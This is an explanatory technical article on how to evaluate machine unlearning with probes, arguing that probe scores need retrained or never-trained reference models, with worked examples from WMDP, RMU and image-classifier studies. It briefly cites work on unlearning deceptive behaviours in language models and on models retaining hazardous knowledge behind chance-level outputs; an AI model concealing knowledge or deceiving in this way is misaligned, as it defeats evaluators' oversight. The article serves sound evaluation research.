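# Controls and baselines for probing unlearned models

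## What a probe on an unlearned model measures

Machine unlearning alters a trained model to remove the influence of some of its training data, or to remove some ability, while leaving the rest of its behaviour roughly unchanged. Interest in it first grew out of privacy regulation, and researchers have since applied it to language models that can answer questions about pathogens or computer intrusion. Retraining the model without the unwanted data would be the cleanest approach, but it is rarely affordable for a large language model. Most methods instead briefly train the existing model further, with the aim of removing the unwanted material.

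The *forget set* is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* is the rest of the training data. The *original model* was trained on both, and the *unlearned model* is the original model after the unlearning method has been applied. For language models, the two sets are usually stand-ins for the actual training data, because nobody can identify every document from which a model learned a fact. To remove knowledge of virology, for example, the developer collects some virology papers for the forget set and some encyclopedia text for the retain set.

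The simplest check on unlearning is to ask the model questions it should no longer be able to answer. Wrong answers prove little, because an unlearned model may still hold the knowledge and merely refuse to answer, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Auditors therefore also look inside the model, usually with a *probe*. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, describe a probe as a small classifier trained to predict some piece of information, such as the right answer to a multiple-choice question, from the model's hidden states. They take high probe accuracy to suggest that the model's representations encode the information even where its outputs don't show it. This interpretation is common and sensible, but the accuracy may also come partly from the classifier's own training or from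 the questions.

### How to build and score a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called the *activations* or hidden state. Each layer adds its result to the list it received, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into scores called *logits*, one for each token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest logits are the most likely to come next. An image classifier has similar parts, with one logit per class at the end.

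The probing procedure runs as follows.

1. Freeze the model, so that its weights stay fixed from here on.
2. Run each question through it and store the activations at one layer and one position. The usual position is the last token, because a model that reads from left to right has only there taken in the whole question and all the options.
3. Divide the questions into two parts. Fit a classifier on the stored activations of one part, with the correct answers as labels.
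4. Score the classifier on the other part and compare its accuracy with the *chance level*, which is the accuracy of random guessing: 25% for four options, 50% for two.
5. Repeat at other layers, because a model may encode an answer at some depths and not at others.

Most auditors choose a linear classifier. For a four-option question with activations $h$, a list of $d$ numbers, it computes

$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_{j} \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}, \qquad k \in \{A, B, C, D\},$$

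and fitting consists of finding the four weight lists $w_k$ and offsets $b_k$ that make the correct answers most probable. With $d = 4{,}096$, a typical size for a model of seven billion parameters, that comes to 16,388 adjustable numbers. A benchmark might supply several hundred training questions. A classifier with so much freedom can fit almost any set of labels on questions it has seen, including nonsense labels, which is why only the score on the held-out part counts. Holding questions out guards against memorised answers. It does nothing to stop the classifier from picking up a general rule that also works on the held-out questions.

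*LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's answers, instead turns each question into two examples, a positive one with a correct answer attached and a negative one with an incorrect answer. It fits a separate logistic regression (a two-way linear classifier) to the last token's activations at each layer, then picks the layer that does best on a development set, a batch of questions held out for this purpose. It reports the average probability that the chosen probe gives to the correct answers in the test set. Chance is about one half in this format, so these scores aren't directly comparable to four-way scores.

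Random guessing is the crudest zero point for a probe's accuracy. An auditor can instead compare against the accuracy of the same kind of probe on another model, called a *reference model*. The original model can serve as a ceiling. The natural zero point is a model that never learned from the forget set, ideally one retrained from scratch on the retain set alone.

### The WMDP probe

The early template for probing unlearned language models came with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Li and colleagues wrote four-option questions on biosecurity (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408). To avoid publishing dangerous material, they asked about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. They then applied unlearning to biosecurity and cybersecurity but not chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's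 general abilities.

Their unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on activations directly. It picks one layer $\ell$ and a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, which then stays fixed, and trains the model to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2,$$

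where $M(t)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, the constant $c$ sets how large the target activations are, and $\alpha$ weighs the two parts against each other. The first part drags the activations on hazardous text towards a large meaningless vector, which later layers have trouble processing. The second holds the activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model. For the hazardous text the team used biology papers and passages from the code-hosting site GitHub; for the ordinary text, Wikitext.

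After unlearning, Zephyr-7B's accuracy in answering questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on biosecurity and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity. The larger Yi-34B fell from 75.3% to 30.7% on biosecurity. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

Li and colleagues trained a four-way linear probe at all layers of the unlearned models, using half of the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions for fitting and the other half for scoring. Accuracy was only slightly better than random for both subjects and for models of different sizes. They concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

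That conclusion rests on a comparison with random guessing. Li and colleagues don't describe a model that had never learned the material, or a test of what the probe could learn by itself. These omissions matter less for a low score than for a high one, because a score near 25% leaves no above-chance accuracy to explain. But a low score may mean only that the probe failed to find knowledge the model still has. Li and colleagues remark that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In a separate experiment with an early version of the method, further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the accuracy. This doesn't show that the knowledge had survived, because the forget set covers the same subject and may have taught it again.

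A scan of every layer also includes layers whose activations the unlearning did not change. In Zephyr-7B, the method sets $\ell = 7$ and updates layers 5 to 7. Activations before layer 5 are therefore identical in the original and unlearned models, and a probe there scores the same on both. Only probes from layer 5 onwards can provide evidence about the unlearning.

Later papers disagree about what this probe read. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) introduces a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A classifier detects prompts on the forgotten subject, and the system corrupts the numerical form in which those prompts enter the model. The paper describes its probing test as the one from the WMDP work, but it trains the probe on the model's output logits, adds the chemistry questions, and counts 25% accuracy as successful unlearning. The WMDP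 paper is clear enough that its probe read more than the output logits. Li and colleagues introduced the probe because models may have more knowledge than their output logits show, and they reported results for all layers.

Whether a probe reads hidden states or logits changes what a low score shows. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directly in models that take images as well as text. The researchers showed each model a picture, asked whether it contained, say, a blue sphere, and fitted linear probes to recover facts about the scene. Probes on the hidden states recovered nearly all of these facts with close to ceiling accuracy, including the colours and materials of objects the question hadn't mentioned. The two logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly held information about what altered the response, such as noise in the image. Probes given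 more logits recovered more of the information the question hadn't asked about. A logit probe reads only what remains after the model has compressed its state into a next-word prediction, so a chance result there doesn't show that earlier layers lack the information.

### A probe that did not notice the forgetting

The other early result, from Zhang, Choshen and Andreas's *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024), pointed the opposite way. They tried to remove skills rather than facts from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 21 tasks that included school science questions, reading comprehension and entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each question they kept the right answer and one wrong one, so chance was 50%. They first trained the model on the correct labels and then on random ones.

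To say how much the model had forgotten, they measured its accuracy on new questions against two anchors, chance and the accuracy after the first round of training:

$$\text{forget ratio} = \frac{\text{accuracy after fine-tuning} - \text{accuracy after forgetting}}{\text{accuracy after fine-tuning} - \tfrac{1}{2}}.$$

If chance is 50%, an accuracy of 55% after forgetting means the model lost 89% of its above-chance accuracy if it had reached 95% before, but only 17% if it had reached 56%. The same final score can therefore mean nearly complete forgetting or hardly any, so a probe score also needs to be compared with a ceiling.

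Results varied widely between tasks. With a training set of 1,000 examples, accuracy after forgetting was 50% on the entailment task RTE and on the yes/no reading questions of BoolQ, but 86% on the ARC benchmark's easier set of science questions. So in some tasks the outputs on new questions had become useless, while in others the random labels had mostly affected the training questions.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the model had lost the skill or only changed its output. They fitted a linear probe on the fifth-to-last layer to classify question-answer pairs as correct or incorrect, using the training set to fit it and the test set to score it. Because the hidden state often has more dimensions than there are examples, they penalised the probe's large weights (regularisation) and stopped the fitting early. They did this for the model as downloaded, after training on correct labels,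 and after training on random labels. Probe accuracy was largely the same in all three, and they called the forgetting shallow at best.

This comparison is better than one with chance because it applies the same probe to the same questions in three states of one model. It is most informative for tasks like RTE, where the model's outputs had fallen to guessing but the probe's accuracy had not fallen with them. Even so, a linear classifier could learn a fair amount about entailment from a thousand labelled examples if the activations still represent the sentences well, and there is little reason to expect training on random labels to destroy that representation. Zhang and colleagues did not probe a model that lacked the skill, and a probe on such a model might have scored just as high.

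Both studies date from 2024, but *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) makes the same inference. It concludes that removal is shallow because probes separate activations about as well after unlearning as before.

### What could explain the score

Suppose a probe on an unlearned model scores 45% on four-option questions. The explanation auditors usually have in mind is that **the knowledge is still there**, meaning that the model still stores the facts it learned from the forget set and the unlearning method only cut their link to the output.

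A rival explanation is that **the probe learned the mapping from its own labels**. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an "attribution problem" created by the predictor's own learning. Any competent model's activations encode the question in rich detail, so a classifier trained on them with many labelled examples may learn the task itself. *Excess Separability* (2026), reviewing earlier probing work, notes that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input. The risk is greater for skills than for isolated facts. Labels on several hundred other questions won't teach a probe which mutation appears in a given virus unless the questions overlap, but they may teach it much of what it needs to judge entailment or grammar.

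**The probe's accuracy may also come from knowledge that was meant to stay.** A model with a decent grasp of general biology can rule out two of four options in many specialist questions without having read the specialist paper, and its activations may reflect that. WMDP is prone to this problem by design, because its questions are close to the dangerous material and also to ordinary biology and computing that a developer wants to keep. Unlearning can also remove this related knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, although virology is a normal university subject. The WMDP probe may have found so little partly because RMU had removed related knowledge as well, which makes chance accuracy of 25% a doubtful target for a method that is supposed to be precise.

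Sometimes the questions give the answer away. The correct option may be the longest, the wrong ones may be implausible, or one letter may be correct more often than the others. In the pairwise format, writing style can also be a clue. In *LUMOS*, the incorrect answers come from the model's own generations where possible. If the correct ones come from a dataset that people wrote, a classifier can score well by telling the two writing styles apart. That score would not be evidence of knowledge in the unlearned model, but the accuracy alone would not show this.

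These can all hold at once. A score of 45% could include a few points from letter frequencies, a larger share from general biology knowledge, and a remainder from forget-set knowledge that unlearning did not remove.

Suppose the probe scores 26%. Either the knowledge is gone, or the model stores it in a form that this probe cannot read. The second possibility does occur in practice. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained two kinds of probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's own final answers on a four-option general-knowledge test. DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The linear probe reached 31.85%, while an attention probe, which learns how to weigh and combine activations across many tokens, reached 87.98%. The same attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.24%, so it was not learning the task on its own. Someone who ran only the linear probe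 would have concluded that the activations held almost no information about the answer.

This worry applies to RMU because its training objective is to distort activations. A newly fitted linear probe can adjust to a shift or stretch that affects all questions alike, but it can't undo a distortion that mixes up the answers nonlinearly. This is the reason for the consensus, reported in *Excess Separability*, that a negative result is weak evidence of absence and shows only that a linear probe could not read the property at the chosen layer and position.

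Each explanation calls for a different test.

| Probe accuracy | Explanation | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance | The knowledge is still there | The same probe on a retrained or other never-trained model, which should score lower |
| Above chance | The probe learned the mapping from its own labels | A control task with randomly assigned labels |
| Above chance | The probe inferred the answer from knowledge meant to stay | The same probe on a never-trained model that has the related knowledge, which should score about as high |
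| Above chance | The questions give the answer away | A question-only baseline, which sees the text and no activations |
| At chance | The knowledge is gone | A positive control: the same probe on the original model, where it should succeed |
| At chance | The model stores it in a form this probe cannot read | Probes of other kinds and greater capacity, at other layers and positions |

The positive control shows only that the probe can read the knowledge in the form the original model stored it. If the unlearning method changed that form, the same probe can fail on the unlearned model even though the knowledge is still there, so interpreting a chance-level result requires both of the last two tests.

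## Comparison with a retrained model

To make a *retrained model*, the developer trains the original architecture again from new random weights, using the same procedure but only the retain set. An auditor can then run the same probe on it. Auditors who compare with random guessing instead assume that the probe would do no better than chance on a model trained without the forget data. Retraining is practical for image classifiers, so researchers have been able to check that assumption there, and it is badly wrong.

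### Why the retrained model is the zero point

A developer who unlearns some data promises a model like the one that would exist if nobody had trained on that data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the usual formal version of this promise. Let $\mathcal{A}(D)$ be the model that the training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ produces from the dataset $D$, let $S$ be the forget set, and let $\mathcal{U}$ be the unlearning method. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so retraining on $D \setminus S$ gives a distribution over models and not a single one. The method achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

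$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, someone who received one of the two models could hardly tell whether it came from retraining or from unlearning.

If unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution of weights, then fitting and scoring a probe in the same way on both gives the same distribution of accuracies. The probe's accuracy on a perfectly unlearned model should therefore match its accuracy on retrained models.

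That accuracy needn't be chance, because a retrained model generalises from the data it still has. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes whose forget set contains one star and two circles. A model retrained without them still classifies the two circles correctly, because the retain set has plenty of other circles. It gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. On the formal definition, then, unlearning has to remove only the *additional* knowledge that came from training on the forget set. The part of a probe's accuracy that can count against an unlearning method is therefore

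$$\text{excess} = \text{Acc}_{\text{probe}}(\text{unlearned model}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{probe}}(\text{retrained model}).$$

If a probe on four-option questions scores 45% on the unlearned model and 40% on the retrained one, the unlearned model is 5 points above the retrained baseline, although it is 20 points above chance. A method that lowered the probe's score to 25% would also miss the goal of matching the retrained model.

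Equal probe accuracy on the unlearned and retrained models is necessary for successful unlearning but not sufficient. The models can still differ at other layers, or in what another kind of probe can read.

### What probes find in retrained image classifiers

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) probed retrained models alongside unlearned ones in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* They removed whole classes from image classifiers, so the forget set contained, for example, every airplane picture in the training data. The classifiers were ResNets, a common type of image network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, three standard collections of small pictures with 10, 100 and 200 classes.

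The study repeated each experiment with different forgotten classes and averaged the results, so that the outcome didn't depend on a single class. On CIFAR-10, it removed each of the ten classes in turn. On CIFAR-100, it removed five single classes, then five groups of ten. On Tiny ImageNet, it removed five single classes and five groups of twenty. Each case had its own retrained model.

Their probe was a new linear classifier over all classes that took the activations just before the network's final layer as input. They fitted it on the full training data, including the forgotten pictures with their correct labels, and scored it on test pictures. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

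| Forgotten classes | Probe on the original model | Probe on the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10, three classes | 94.0% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-100, one class | 75.0% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ten classes | 75.9% | 60.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, one class | 60.8% | 46.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, twenty classes | 66.1% | 30.4% |

The retrained models' own outputs had 0% accuracy on the forgotten classes because the models had never learned to predict them. Yet the probe scored far above chance in every row. An auditor who used 10% as the baseline on CIFAR-10 would have concluded that a network never trained on airplanes had failed to forget them.

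Gao and colleagues attribute this to the transferability of the representations, which engineers usually consider an advantage because it lets them reuse a network for a new task. For example, a network trained on every CIFAR-10 class except cats has to compute features such as fur texture, ear shape and body proportions to tell dogs from horses, deer and frogs. Cat pictures produce a somewhat different combination of these features than typical dog or frog pictures do, so they occupy their own region of the activation space, though it overlaps with others. The network's final layer was not trained to separate that region from the rest, but a probe given 5,000 labelled cat pictures learns to do so.

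This explanation also fits the lower scores for large groups. Each group of ten CIFAR-100 classes consisted of two complete superclasses of five related classes, so the retrained network had not seen the classes most closely related to each forgotten class either. With twenty classes missing, the probe must also distinguish the unseen classes from one another, using features that were never trained to separate them.

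In the single-class CIFAR-100 row, the retrained model unexpectedly scores ten points above the original. Results varied widely across the five classes (standard deviations of 5.9 points for the retrained models and 11.6 for the original), so part of the gap may be noise. The probe may also contribute. A trained network maps the pictures it has fitted to tight clusters, one per class, while pictures of an unseen class scatter between the clusters. A probe can then learn to assign any scattered picture to the forgotten class. This would raise accuracy on that class and lower it on the retained ones, whose test pictures sometimes scatter too. The CIFAR-10 results show the drop on retained classes. With one class forgotten, the probe's accuracy on the retained classes was 94.0% for the original model and 90.5% for the retrained models. With three forgotten, it was 94.0% and 85.6%. Accuracy on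 the forgotten class alone can therefore overstate how well the probe performs on the reference model, so an auditor should also report accuracy on the retained classes.

A model described as "retrained" may still have learned about the forgotten class. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a vision transformer, a different type of image network, starting from weights already trained on ImageNet, a very large photo collection. Their "retrained" model began from the same weights and skipped the forgotten class only in the last, short stage of training. ImageNet has many pictures of dogs, birds and ships, so this model had learned about most of the forgotten classes before the experiment began. On one CIFAR-10 class, the probe scored 97.7% on this model and 98.2% on the original, a gap too small to grade any unlearning method.

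### Reading the unlearning methods against the retrained model

Gao and colleagues' main finding is that, after many unlearning methods, a model's outputs suggest it has forgotten a class, but a linear probe on its activations recovers nearly the original accuracy. They explain this by a misalignment between the network's last layer and the activations below it. The last layer has one list of weights per class and picks the class whose weights best match the picture's activations. After unlearning, the forgotten class's weights no longer point towards the activations of its pictures, but those activations still cluster together. They show that, in an idealised network, gradient ascent on the forgotten class (training that raises the error on it) makes its weights point directly away from those activations.

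They tested seven methods:

- **Fine-tuning** continues training on the retain set and relies on the network to forget the rest.
- **Random labels** trains the network on forgotten pictures with wrong labels.
- **SalUn** does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.
- **NegGrad+** combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.
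- **SCRUB** trains the network to copy the original model on the retain set and to diverge from it on the forget set.
- **UNSIR** damages the network with noise designed for the forgotten class and then repairs it on retained data.
- **SVD** edits the weights directly, to suppress the directions that the forgotten class uses.

The table below gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes. The "share left" is the probe's accuracy on the unlearned model minus its accuracy on the retrained model, divided by the same difference for the original model. It is 1 if the probe does as well as on the original model and 0 if it does as well as on the retrained model.

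| Model | CIFAR-10, one class | Share left | Tiny ImageNet, twenty classes | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 1 | 66.1% | 1 |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 0.91 | 56.5% | 0.73 |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 0.91 | 57.8% | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.7% | 0.74 | 63.8% | 0.94 |
| UNSIR | 85.3% | 0.48 | 61.1% | 0.86 |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 0 | 30.4% | 0 |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | −0.15 | 56.9% | 0.74 |
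| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | −0.62 | 54.7% | 0.68 |
| SVD | 61.8% | −0.93 | 63.6% | 0.93 |

On a single CIFAR-10 class, SalUn and random labels only appeared to forget. Their outputs never named the forgotten class, but the probe still found over 90% of what separates the original model from a retrained one. The comparison doesn't support the same conclusion for SCRUB. Its probe accuracy of 74.8% is far above the 10% chance level, but 2.6 points below that of a network that never saw the class. That difference is small next to the spread between forgotten classes, which was 8 points for SCRUB. NegGrad+ and SVD fall clearly below the retrained models, so any problems they have don't come from leftover knowledge of this class that a linear probe can read.

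The main finding holds for all seven methods on twenty Tiny ImageNet classes, where none came within 24 points of the retrained model. Fine-tuning and SVD also failed the output test, with output accuracy of 51% and 59% on the forgotten classes. The other five methods cut output accuracy to under 10%, but a probe still recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Gao and colleagues report the retrained models' high scores and call them remarkable, but they use the probe's accuracy itself as the measure and treat lower as always better. With the retrained models as the baseline, their evidence supports the narrower claim that some methods leave nearly everything in place, and that which methods do so depends on the dataset and on how much they had to remove.

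### The Information Difference Index

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) had already based a measure on the retrained model in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*. They first showed that a method can easily pass tests of outputs alone.

Their demonstration, *head distillation*, divides a network into an encoder, which computes the activations, and a head, which turns them into class scores. In a ResNet-18, the head is a single linear layer. They froze the original model's encoder and trained only the head to copy the original model's outputs, but with the forgotten class's score set to negative infinity. The head therefore learned to behave as if that class did not exist and to treat the other classes as before.

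Head distillation took 6.2 seconds to forget one CIFAR-10 class, roughly 30 to 60 times faster than the competing methods, and the resulting model never classified that class correctly. It ranked first on a membership inference test, in which a second classifier tries to guess from the outputs whether a picture was in the training data. It ranked second on a measure of how far the output probabilities differ from those of a retrained model. But because its encoder is identical to the original's, any probe on the encoder's activations must score exactly what it scores on the original model. Gao and colleagues later found that most ordinary methods also cut output accuracy on forgotten CIFAR classes about as well when they changed only the last layer.

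Jeon and colleagues then tested how easily someone could undo the forgetting. They replaced the head of every model, including the original and retrained ones, with a randomly initialized head. They then froze the encoders and trained the new heads on a random 2% of the training data. For CIFAR-10 that is 1,000 images, about 100 of them from the forgotten class. The retrained model's new head reached at most 41% accuracy on the forgotten class, while new heads on the encoders from SalUn, random labels and a third method, Bad-T, exceeded 82%.

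The new head is a linear probe trained on very little data, and the small sample seems to widen the gap between the unlearned and retrained models. Gao and colleagues' probe, trained on all the training pictures, separated SalUn from the retrained model by 15 points on the same dataset and type of network. The new head, trained on 2% of the pictures, separated them by over 40 points. The two teams trained their networks differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a wider gap makes sense, because a probe that sees fewer labels can learn less about the class by itself and depends more on how well the encoder has already separated it.

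The *Information Difference Index* (IDI) extends the comparison from the last layer to the whole encoder. It uses *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity tells you about another, which is zero if the two are unrelated. Let $Y$ be 1 if a picture belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise, and let $Z_\ell$ be the activations at layer $\ell$. Then $I(Z_\ell; Y)$ measures how well layer $\ell$ distinguishes forgotten pictures from retained ones. The index is

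$$\text{IDI} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( I(Z_\ell^{\text{unlearned}}; Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\text{retrained}}; Y) \right)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( I(Z_\ell^{\text{original}}; Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\text{retrained}}; Y) \right)}.$$

The numerator sums, over all layers, how much more information the unlearned model holds than the retrained one. The denominator is the same sum for the original model. In practice, Jeon and colleagues measure after each block of layers rather than after every layer.

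Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for activations with thousands of dimensions, so they estimate it by training a classifier-like network at each layer:

1. Freeze the unlearned model up to layer $\ell$.
2. Take the architecture of the remaining layers, give it fresh random weights and add a linear layer at the end. This network, $f$, turns $Z_\ell$ into a short vector.
3. Create two trainable vectors, $g(0)$ for retained pictures and $g(1)$ for forgotten ones.
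4. For batches of $K$ pictures from both sets, train $f$ and $g$ to maximise

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{\exp\left(f(Z^{(k)}) \cdot g(Y^{(k)})\right)}{\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k'=1}^{K} \exp\left(f(Z^{(k)}) \cdot g(Y^{(k')})\right)}.$$

This quantity, known as InfoNCE, is large when each picture's vector matches the vector for its own label better than it matches the vectors for the batch's labels as a whole. It is a lower bound on the mutual information, so a badly trained $f$ makes a layer appear to contain less information than it does. The estimator is in effect a probe, and it is powerful at early layers, where $f$ contains most of a network.

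An IDI of 1, the value for head distillation, means that the encoder distinguishes the forgotten class as well as the original model's encoder does. A value of 0 means that it does so only as well as a retrained model's encoder. A negative value means that the unlearned model holds less information about the forgotten class than the retrained one, which Jeon and colleagues call *over-unlearning*.

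On Jeon and colleagues' index, SalUn scored 0.94 for one CIFAR-10 class, random labels 0.83, fine-tuning 0.67 and SCRUB −0.06. These scores are close to the shares left in Gao and colleagues' probe accuracies (0.91, 0.91, 0.74 and −0.15 respectively), although the two teams worked separately and measured different things. The results differ for NegGrad+, which scored 0.33 on the index but fell well below the retrained model under the linear probe. The difference may come from the method's settings or from the layers before the last, which the linear probe does not test. Jeon and colleagues' method, COLA, scored 0.01. It trains the encoder on retained images so that forgotten ones collapse into the other classes' clusters.

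The formula's sums add positive and negative differences, so a model with too much information at some layers and too little at others can score 0. The ratio also means little when the original and retrained models hardly differ. Applying the same normalisation to the probe accuracies for a single CIFAR-100 class, where the retrained model scored higher than the original, would make the denominator negative and reverse the scale.

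### Is less than the retrained model better?

Several methods end up with lower probe accuracy than the retrained model, and Gao and colleagues treat this as a success. They modify existing methods by fixing each class's last-layer weights to the average activation of that class's images, so that a method can't hide a class by changing those weights and has to change the activations. With this change, UNSIR reduced probe accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class to 31.2%, compared with 77.4% for the retrained model. In Gao and colleagues' results, 11 of the 30 combinations of method and setting are above the retrained baseline, although they describe the modified methods as consistently below it.

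If the developer promised to delete data, 31.2% is also an error, because it is below the reference. No retrained model would score this low on the class, so anyone with a few retrained models for comparison could tell that someone had singled it out. If the developer is worried about misuse, a score below the reference may be welcome, since an attacker who trains a new last layer would recover less. The retrained model's score is then an upper limit rather than a target.

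The modified UNSIR's low score came with a loss of accuracy. It got 91.8% on retained CIFAR-10 classes, against 94.7% for the retrained model. Jeon and colleagues tested a method that keeps the early layers and retrains the last ten on retained data. On ImageNet its index was −0.05, which looks nearly perfect, but its test accuracy was 65.8%, against 75.9% for the retrained model. The index measures only how well the encoder singles out the forgotten class, so it doesn't reflect lost accuracy on other classes. A low score may also mean that the method scrambled the activations into a form the probe can't read, as may have happened with RMU.

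### Can any method match a retrained model?

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that matching a retrained model is an ill-posed goal for a common class of unlearning methods. They call a method *local* if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set, as plain gradient ascent does. Modern language models learn in stages, such as pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training, and two models can go through the same stages in different orders. A local method that doesn't account for the order cannot, in general, make both models match the same retrained model.

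They prove this for linear regression with more parameters than data. Take two models, trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, with weights that differ by $\Delta\theta_0$. Gradient ascent on a forget set with inputs $X_U$ and $k$ examples adds to each model's weights a term that depends on its current weights and on the labels. The labels are the same for both models and cancel when one subtracts the updates, which leaves

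$$\Delta\theta_t = \left(I + \tfrac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U\right)^t \Delta\theta_0$$

after $t$ steps of size $\eta$. The matrix in brackets stretches every direction that the forget set covers, so the difference grows exponentially in those directions, and so do the differences between the two models' predictions. After enough steps, at most one of the models can be within a given distance of the retrained one.

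Yu and colleagues then looked for the same effect in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each base model in four stages (following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests). They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last, kept the other three in the same order, and then unlearned the refusals. In the smallest Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusing by 7.9 when refusals had come first in training and by only 0.2 when they had come last. Without the refusal stage, the four training recipes are identical, so the four models share one retrained target, and they can't all have reached it.

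The depth of the forgetting also varied with training order. In a smaller experiment, the team taught a model two phrasings of each unsafe answer, then applied unlearning to only one. The other phrasing also became unlikely in two of six training orders and survived in the other four.

The result limits what local methods can achieve, but the retrained model can still serve as a reference. An auditor can measure how far a method falls short of a target it never reaches, and the difference between an IDI of 0.94 and one of 0.01 remains informative. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, the proof also doesn't cover methods that use retained data, which include NegGrad+, SCRUB, UNSIR and RMU. They didn't train the retrained model in their experiments, but inferred the failure from how the four models diverge.

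Their argument does count against requiring exact equality. Retrained models differ from one another even when only the random seed changes, and an auditor needs to know how much they vary before calling a small excess a failure. The developer also has to retrain with the stages in their original order, because that order is part of the recipe.

### Removing data or removing an ability

For language models, the most important objection concerns what unlearning is meant to achieve. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different aims. The first, which they call *untraining*, is to undo the influence of particular training examples, as when a person asks a company to delete their records. The second, for which they reserve the word *unlearning*, is to remove everything like the examples in the forget set, as when a developer wants a model to know nothing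 about making pathogens and the forget set only illustrates the subject.

The reference model for untraining is $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$, which is retrained without the forget set $S$. For unlearning an ability, it is $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of that ability. In the image experiments, the forget set contained every training picture of the class, so the two reference models are the same and the ambiguity between the aims doesn't affect the comparison.

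If the forget set contains only some of the training data on a topic, a model retrained without it may still learn the topic. Suppose a developer collects a few thousand virology papers as the forget set. A model retrained without those papers would still learn virology from textbooks, reviews and other literature, and a probe would score almost as well on it as on the original model. An unlearning method that changed nothing would therefore pass the comparison. The relevant reference is a model trained without any virology data. Its probe accuracy would be lower, though perhaps still above chance because of what it learned about biology in general.

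The distinction changes which data the developer leaves out when retraining. Chance performance still isn't the baseline, because both definitions compare the unlearned model with one trained on less data.

Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't fit every ability. A general skill such as detecting edges in images comes from many different examples, and no natural subset of the data exists whose removal would erase it. They also note that some forget sets for large language models may never have been in the training data. Because these sets are only stand-ins for the real training examples, even someone with the money to retrain wouldn't know what to leave out.

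## Reference models for language models that cannot be retrained

Retraining a language model for each audit costs too much. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100s, and the compute contract for all the runs came to $476,000. A single retrained copy also doesn't show how much retrained models vary. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) notes that the guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies of a model, which nobody could afford at this scale.

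It is also hard to decide which documents to leave out. O'Brien and colleagues took keywords from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biosecurity forget set and searched a web corpus of 410 million documents for them. About 34 million documents (8.42%) contained at least two of the keywords. A classifier then reviewed these matches and rated about 4 million (0.94% of the corpus) more likely than not to be relevant. Both methods are reasonable ways to find the same knowledge, but keyword matching alone would remove about nine times as many documents.

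Auditors of language models therefore need to make or find a substitute that was never trained on the target knowledge. Any other difference between the substitute and the original model will affect the excess they calculate.

### Fictitious facts added by fine-tuning

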